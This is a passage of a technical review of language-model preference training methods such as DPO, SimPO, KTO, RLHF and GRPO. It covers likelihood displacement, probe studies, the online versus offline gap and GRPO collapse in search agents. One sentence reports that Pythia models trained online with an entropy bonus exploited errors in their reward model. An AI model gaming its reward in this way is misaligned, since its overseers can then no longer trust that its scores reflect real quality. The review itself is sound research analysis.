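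This agrees with Shi and colleagues' results and has a similar weakness. At the extreme values of α, the margins also grew less, so these runs may have learned less from the data. Tuning the learning rate separately for each α would show how much of the pattern remains.

With full tuning, AlphaPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate from SimPO's 42.05% to 45.37%, while the model diverged from its starting point about as much as it did with SimPO. A difference in how far the models moved is therefore unlikely to explain this gain. AlphaPO also had a slightly higher length-adjusted win rate on Gemma 2, but it did worse than both SimPO and DPO on Arena-Hard.

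The advantage was smaller in mathematics. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned a pairwise loss with AlphaPO's reward, and it scored 0.5 points higher than SimPO on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 points higher on Qwen2.5-14B. DPO scored higher than both methods.

### Do other methods change models in the same way?

An explanation developed for DPO may not hold for a method with a similar loss. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, DPO and IPO went through the same two phases. Probability first spread more evenly over the ten most likely next tokens, then concentrated on fewer of them, often around the time answer quality began to fall. This concentration resembles the squeezing effect, since the chosen responses were still losing likelihood.

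With the hinge loss, probability instead kept spreading out, and the ten most likely tokens together lost some of it to less likely ones. This can make the output more random. For instance, a model may switch between languages. A method designed to stop squeezing would not address this problem.

One can also compare what training changes inside the models. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six methods to three small models. Two of the methods, PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), are forms of reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to tell chosen from rejected responses using only a model's internal activations. These are the accuracies at the best layer, in percent:

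| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| DPO | 76.7 | 80.3 | 84.7 |
| ORPO | 76.9 | 78.6 | 85.4 |
| SimPO | 76.6 | 84.6 | 89.1 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| KTO | 92.2 | 95.8 | 97.0 |
| GRPO | 81.8 | 94.6 | 94.8 |

DPO and SimPO have closely related losses, but DPO made preferences harder to read from the activations of Llama and Qwen, while SimPO had almost no effect on this. Neither DPO nor ORPO made preferences harder to read in SmolLM3. In an analysis with crosscoders, which are networks that describe the activations of two models with a shared set of features, DPO mostly changed the direction of features that the original model already had, while ORPO weakened many of them.

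Sinha and colleagues attribute the lower probe accuracy under DPO and ORPO to these methods' direct use of differences between log-probabilities, but SimPO's loss uses such differences too. The researchers attribute KTO's high accuracy to a heavier penalty on undesirable responses, although their settings gave desirable and undesirable responses the same weight.

The methods also differed in learning rate and training data, not only in their losses. ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's, which might explain why Llama's average score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations out of ten, dropped from 6.33 to 2.12 under ORPO. SimPO trained small added matrices at a tenth of the learning rate that Yuan and colleagues used for the same kind of training, so it may have changed the models very little. KTO used a version of UltraFeedback that doesn't keep responses in pairs, and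 each probe drew its examples from the version that matched its method, so KTO's probe may have had an easier task.

The description of the probes is also inconsistent. The main text says the activations come from the final token of each response, but the appendix says they come from the final token of the prompt. At that point the model hasn't processed either response, so its activations would be identical for both and no probe could distinguish them.

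Changes in probe accuracy also did not match changes in answer quality. On Qwen3-4B, DPO lowered probe accuracy by 4.3 points, but the MT-Bench score rose from 7.35 to 7.39. KTO raised probe accuracy by 8 points, but the MT-Bench score fell to 7.28. With only 80 graded turns per model, such small differences in score mean little. The results are a reason to check each method and model separately, but they don't show that one loss function damages a model more than another.

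Sinha and colleagues cite an earlier case study that suggests a more specific mechanism to test. In that study, DPO made toxic features harder to detect in a model's early layers and moved them to later ones. Sinha and colleagues' own experiment covers general preferences, so it doesn't show whether SimPO, KTO or PPO has the same effect on toxic features. One could train copies of a single model on the same toxicity pairs with each method, stop training when their outputs are equally toxic, and compare their layers. Intervening on the affected features would also show whether they cause the change in output, which probes alone can't establish.

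## Do the explanations hold for online training and reinforcement learning?

Most of the evidence so far comes from training on a fixed set of preference pairs. Online training and reinforcement learning also lower the probability of some responses, but the model has just generated those responses itself and usually gives them high probability.

### Why likely rejected responses should do less harm

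Ren and Sutherland's account predicts milder side effects from on-policy pairs, because squeezing is strongest when the rejected token is unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which applies the same analysis to models that process images and text, also traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses for which the loss is already small. On-policy pairs should contain fewer easy negatives. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) checked 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts and found that every starting model gave its own responses a higher average probability than responses from other sources.

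The effects of rejecting fresh samples also cancel out on average. In the earlier example with four tokens, A's probability changes by −0.154 per unit step if A is the rejected token, by +0.266 if B is, by +0.134 if C is and by +0.098 if D is. Weighted by how often the model would sample each token (0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02), these changes add up to zero. So if a judge rejected the model's own samples at random, the favourite token would gain nothing on average. This balance disappears when the samples come from another model or from a much earlier version of the same one.

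### Fresh pairs against fixed pairs

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) varied how old the samples were when the model learned from them. One set of experiments rewarded language models according to the length of their responses. PPO improved faster with more recent samples when the reward favoured very short responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, but the age of the samples made little difference when the reward favoured responses of about average length. Similarly, DPO learned faster and reached a better result with fresh pairs than with fixed pairs, but only when the rewarded lengths were far from the usual ones.

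These results concern output quality. The same study's results on displacement do not support the simple prediction. When Pythia-1.4B was trained with DPO on pairs it had generated before training, both the chosen and the rejected responses lost likelihood. When Mistral-7B was trained on UltraFeedback pairs from other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the chosen responses gained likelihood and the rejected ones lost it. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's capacity and the greater contrast between the UltraFeedback responses. The two runs differ in model, dataset and source of responses, so they can't show which of these mattered. They do show that off-policy pairs need not cause displacement and that pairs from the starting model can.

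*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) made a cleaner comparison by using the IPO loss both online and offline, on models with 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter preference model took the place of human judges and labelled the original pairs. A smaller preference model trained on those labels judged the online samples. Online training gave better results on all four tasks at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best results were also better.

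The researchers then saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new model on them offline, so it saw the same responses and labels as the online model in a different order. On three of the four tasks, it did little better than ordinary offline training. With slight shuffling, performance stayed the same for a while before dropping, so the samples need not come from exactly the current model. This supports the looser use of "on-policy" in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which includes pairs from a recent checkpoint.

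When Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with SFT on the better response of each pair, which has no negative gradient, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. Old samples therefore seem to do more damage when the loss lowers the probability of some of them. We would expect this if it is harmful to lower the probability of responses that are already unlikely under the current model, but the researchers did not measure where the probability went.

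They did track the winning responses in the original dataset. The average log-probability of these responses fell in every experiment, including the online ones, and fell most in ordinary offline training. The drop in the online runs isn't likelihood displacement, because those models never trained on the original responses. A model that learns to write better responses will often make older ones less likely.

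The online models' implicit rewards were also higher for the winner in less than half of the original pairs, compared with 60–70% for the offline models. The online models still produced better responses, so a wide margin on a fixed dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for good output.

### Why on-policy pairs still made models comply

The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues seems to contradict the prediction. The two models trained on response pairs they had generated themselves, yet their refusal rates still fell sharply. The prediction and this result can both be correct, because on-policy sampling addresses only one of the causes of displacement.

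Sampling from the model makes unlikely rejected tokens rarer, which weakens squeezing. But the chosen and rejected responses remain at least as similar, and can become more so, because the same model wrote both. Most pairs in the refusal data consisted of two refusals, so lowering the probability of the rejected one could also lower that of the chosen one, however likely both were at the start.

This explanation fits the runs in which refusal rates did not collapse, since both the filtered on-policy pairs and the off-policy pairs contrasted clearly different responses. The similarity of the two responses in a pair therefore seems to matter more here than their source. The pairs were on-policy only at the start of training, and the high learning rate would have quickly made them outdated.

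A fuller test would vary the two factors independently, using on-policy and off-policy pairs with the same number of similar and dissimilar responses in each. Generating new pairs after every update would then show how much of the collapse came from outdated samples.

### The gap between RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning might also outperform DPO for reasons unrelated to side effects on probabilities. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap between RLHF and DPO into a part that remains even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and a part that comes from limited data. It measures performance by the objective both methods share, the true reward minus the KL penalty.

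The first part, the representation gap, depends on what the networks can express:

| Reward model can express the true reward | Policy can express the optimal policy | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| No | No | Either can be better |

In the second row, RLHF first learns the true reward and then finds the best policy that the network can express. DPO has to fit preferences between responses from the reference model, and may use its limited capacity on pairs of responses that a good policy would never produce. Shi, Song and colleagues give an example in which even a carefully designed online version of DPO doesn't match RLHF. In the third row, RLHF loses information when it fits an inadequate reward model to the preferences, whereas DPO uses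 them directly. In the last row, if both networks can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

The second part, the statistical gap, arises because a simple reward can require a complicated policy. In the earlier two-step example, where only a correct answer was rewarded, a reward model needs to learn one rule, that a correct answer gets a reward of 2. A DPO policy must also learn how good each first step is (1.91 for the right one and 0.49 for the wrong one), which depends on how often the reference model would finish correctly from there.

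Shi, Song and colleagues turn this into a proof for responses of two tokens. Each first token has d features, but its reward depends on only k of them, with k much smaller than d. The second token adds a reward that depends on a single feature of the pair. To choose the first token well, the DPO policy must take into account the average effect of the second token under the reference model, and this average can involve all d features. With n preference pairs, the squared error in the reward differences is then, apart from constants:

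- k log d / n for a reward model that may use only k features
- √(k log d / n) for a reward model trained with a penalty on the size of its weights, which is much easier to compute
- at least d / n for DPO, once n is around d² or larger

With d = 1,000, k = 10 and a million pairs, these expressions come to 0.00007 for the first reward model, 0.008 for the second and 0.001 for DPO. The first reward model clearly beats DPO. The error bound for the second is larger than DPO's error, and remains so as n increases. The proof therefore shows an advantage only for the reward model that is hard to compute, although the easier one may do better than its bound.

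The construction also assumes that the second token's reward is already known, and the main theorem doesn't extend directly to three or more tokens. An ordinary reward model has no built-in limit on the number of features, so it may benefit less.

Small experiments with GPT-2 Large agree with the general direction. RLHF did better than online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen, and online DPO did better when the reward model was weakened instead. Reward models also ranked responses more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards when both had few training pairs. This last result is evidence of a statistical gap, but it doesn't show that sparse rewards cause it.

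### Does this compete with the gradient accounts?

Neither part of the gap depends on a token-level effect. Both are differences between the solutions that two procedures reach, and would exist even if a perfect optimiser went directly to the best fit. Likelihood displacement, gradient entanglement and squeezing concern the path that gradient steps take, so both kinds of explanation can be true of the same run.

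The explanations do compete when applied to a measured gap in performance. If RLHF beats DPO by five points, the cause could be a better estimate of the reward, fewer harmful updates or both. The explanations also imply different remedies. More preference data should narrow the statistical gap, but in a toy problem Tajwar and colleagues found that adding prompts made the likelihood of the chosen responses fall instead of rise.

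The shuffled run by Tang and colleagues is a partial test. A separate preference model had labelled its pairs, so it had the same statistical advantage as the online run, yet it did worse than the online run on three of four tasks. Better reward estimates alone can't explain that difference. Limited capacity may explain some of it, because when the researchers enlarged the policy to 11 billion parameters, the shuffled runs came closer to the online ones on two of the three tasks tested.

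A shared optimum also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) show in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that SimPO, without its length normalisation and target margin, has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied output in place of the KL penalty. They then trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters online with such a bonus. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three soon exploited errors in the reward model. The 2.8-billion model failed to beat its SFT version even at a twentieth of that rate. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, however, was stable at 10⁻⁶. These are single runs, but they give reason not to assume that SimPO's offline results carry over to its online counterpart.

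### How GRPO weights a group of responses

Developers often use GRPO for reinforcement learning on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. For each prompt, the model generates a group of G responses, and each response i gets a reward rᵢ. GRPO turns the rewards into weights, called advantages, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

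If correct responses earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and a share p of the group is correct, each correct response has the advantage √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). For a group of eight this gives:

| Correct responses | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

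GRPO's advantages always add up to zero within each group of responses. The rarer outcome gets the larger weight, so GRPO strongly lowers the probability of a single wrong response to an easy question. If all responses are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and GRPO makes no update.

When the samples are fresh, the gradient step is

Δθ = (η/N) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | x)

where N is the total number of tokens in the group. Every token of a response gets the same advantage, just as every token in DPO gets the same βc. With a group of two, one correct and one wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1. The step is then η/N times g⁺ − g⁻, which is the direction of a DPO step on that pair.

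If the model makes several updates on the same group, GRPO also clips them. It divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model generated the response. Once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε for a token in a correct response, or drops below 1 − ε for a token in a wrong one, GRPO stops pushing that token further. With ε = 0.2, a token in a wrong response that started at 0.5 is no longer pushed down once its probability falls below 0.4. For the next group, the ratio is calculated from the probabilities of the model that generated that group.

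### Lazy likelihood displacement

The first-order formula from the section on gradient entanglement extends to groups of responses. The log-probability of a correct response i changes in proportion to the sum of Aⱼ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ over all responses j in the group, where Aⱼ is the advantage of response j and gⱼ is the gradient of its log-probability. Other correct responses usually increase this sum, and wrong responses similar to response i decrease it.

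Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for this effect and called it lazy likelihood displacement. It occurs for a correct response y⁺ if

log π(y⁺ | x) after training < log π(y⁺ | x) before training + ε

where ε is zero or a small positive number, unrelated to the clipping limit. With ε = 0, this is ordinary displacement of one response. A positive ε also counts responses that became only slightly more likely, so the number of cases depends on where one sets the limit.

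The researchers tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on mathematical problems. For each problem, they sampled eight responses and kept the problem only if some were correct and some wrong. They made one GRPO update on that problem, measured the average change in the correct responses' log-probability, and reset the model before the next problem. Resetting rules out interference from other problems, which had complicated several of the DPO experiments.

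For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the correct responses became less likely on a significant share of the questions. For the two Qwen models, many correct responses became only slightly more likely. The researchers then repeated the updates with all negative advantages set to zero. The likelihood of the correct responses rose much more, several times as much on many questions. On some questions, however, it rose less for the Qwen mathematics model without the negative advantages, so making wrong responses less likely can also help.

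The wrong responses behind the smallest gains were often nearly right. In one example, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. It listed the primes correctly and explained the method, but left 29 out of the final list and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO pushes down the probability of every token in this response, including the correct steps that it shares with the correct solutions.

### Sparing the correct steps in wrong responses

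The remedy, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), scores each token in a wrong response by how much lowering its probability would hurt the correct responses. The score sums the token's effect on every token of the correct responses, using the measure of one position's effect on another from Razin and colleagues' theory. NTHR weakens or removes the downward push on tokens that score above a threshold, which is set by the correct responses' average effect on one another. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which extends Ren and Sutherland's framework to GRPO, also describes a score that identifies harmful tokens before an update.

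In the single-update test, removing the push on the selected tokens improved the change in the correct responses' likelihood on every question. Removing it from the same number of random tokens helped much less. This is good evidence that the score identifies the tokens responsible.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. After full training runs, the models had these average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

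| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, harder training problems | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |

NTHR is ahead in every row, but the benchmarks are small. The largest gain, 2.42 points for the 3-billion model, comes entirely from one benchmark, AMC, where the score rose from 35.0% to 47.5%. Each AMC question is worth 2.5 points, so this is a difference of five questions. The average over the other four fell slightly. This comparison also leaves out the control with random tokens.

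With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training without any negative gradient raised the likelihood of many correct responses much more than ordinary GRPO did, but it scored 39.84%, 1.3 points lower. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion about DPO, that lowering the likelihood of responses may be part of why it generalises better than SFT.

### Collapse in search agents

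A follow-up study links the effect to a much more serious failure. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions with a search engine. The model writes a query, reads the results, and can search again before it answers. With ordinary GRPO, training collapsed within 300 steps for all four models, and the reward dropped to zero.

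The researchers describe three phases. At first the reward rose while the likelihood of correct responses stayed flat. In the run they describe in most detail, this likelihood then declined slowly between steps 60 and 120, while the reward kept rising. After about step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large and training failed. When they repeated the single-update test at different stages of training, correct responses lost likelihood on more than half of the questions between steps 120 and 140.

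They call this a death spiral. Displacement makes the model less confident, less confident responses produce larger gradients, and these cause more displacement. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits is bounded, as shown earlier, so low confidence must make the update explode in some other way. One possible route is GRPO's clipping. For wrong responses, it limits how far the ratio of new to old probability can fall but not how far it can rise, and the ratio multiplies the gradient. A token that starts with a probability of 0.5 can reach a ratio of at most 2, whereas one that rises from 0.001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 10, which multiplies its gradient by ten.

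Search makes the problem worse in two ways. First, wrong responses often begin with a good query. By step 140, the first query in about 60% of wrong responses retrieved the same documents as a correct response, and GRPO lowered the probability of these queries along with that of the wrong answers. Second, the model did not write the retrieved passages, and its predictions after them are less certain. The more searches a response contained, the less likely its tokens became.

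A penalty called LLDS is meant to stop the decline. It applies to responses with an advantage of zero or more, and only when a whole query or answer has become less likely since the model generated it. It then penalises the tokens that lost probability. Without the penalty, the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model collapsed at around step 200. A weak penalty delayed the collapse to about step 220, and one twenty times as strong prevented it.

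The next table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering benchmarks. The GRPO figures are previously published results from the best checkpoint before collapse.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 |

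A version of LLDS with a weaker penalty on the final answer raised the 3-billion-parameter base model's average score to 0.440. The abstract reports a gain of 45.2%, but the gain calculated from the two averages is 41%.

The result with different penalty strengths is stronger evidence than the three phases alone, because it shows that preventing the decline also prevents the collapse. However, LLDS slows the model's changes in general, since it resists changes to many of its previous responses. Comparing it with a KL penalty that slowed the model equally, without singling out correct responses, would show whether preserving the likelihood of correct responses is what prevents the collapse. Negative gradients can't be the whole cause, because PPO also lowers the probability of responses, and earlier studies found it comparatively stable on this task.

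### What carries over from DPO

Three conditions behind displacement in DPO are also present in GRPO. Both methods lower the probability of some responses, they do so through parameters that all responses share, and the good and bad responses can be very similar. Such similarity may be even more common in GRPO, because one model writes the whole group of responses. Razin and colleagues' theory applies to GRPO with little change, and the single-update test supports it.

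Other conditions differ:

| | DPO on a fixed dataset | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | Chosen before training | New samples throughout training |
| Size of the push | Shrinks as the pair's margin grows | Depends on the share of correct responses in the group |
| Limit on each update | None | Clipping, for the tokens that GRPO pushes |
| Correct responses per prompt | Usually one | Often several |

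Fresh samples should reduce squeezing. DPO can keep pushing down a response that the model would no longer generate, while GRPO stops once the model stops generating it. This also explains why GRPO can work without a weight like c. Rafailov and colleagues' baseline with a constant weight broke down on fixed pairs, but that training repeatedly used the same rejected responses.

GRPO's group average helps to assign credit. If all eight responses contain the same token after the same text, the pushes on that token cancel exactly, as they do for a shared prefix in DPO. Suppose instead that four responses are correct and four are wrong, and a useful step appears in all the correct ones and two of the wrong ones. If the pushes carry over fully between responses, the step gets four pushes up and two down. In a DPO pair where both responses contain the step, it would get one push up and one down.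 GRPO can therefore use a single group to do some of the averaging that DPO needs many pairs to do.

Clipping protects correct responses less than it seems to. It limits only each token's own contribution to the update, so a correct response can still lose probability through the contributions of similar wrong responses. Clipping also doesn't affect the first update on a new group of responses, and displacement occurred in that update in the single-update test.

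Measurements of finished models suggest that much of GRPO's effect does cancel. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared next-token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning in Qwen2.5-32B. GRPO hardly changed the probabilities at more than 98% of positions. DAPO, a variant that allows larger upward changes, hardly changed them at more than 83%. Where probabilities did change, they mostly moved between tokens that were already plausible. SFT changed many more positions. Many positions would hardly change under any method, though, because the model is already nearly certain of the next token. The study did not include DPO, so we don't know whether DPO's changes are as concentrated.

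Displacement can also be less harmful when there are several correct responses, because accuracy need not suffer if one correct solution becomes less likely and another becomes more likely. In the search experiments, the reward kept rising for about 60 steps after the likelihood of correct responses began to fall, so the decline at first indicated instability rather than worse answers.
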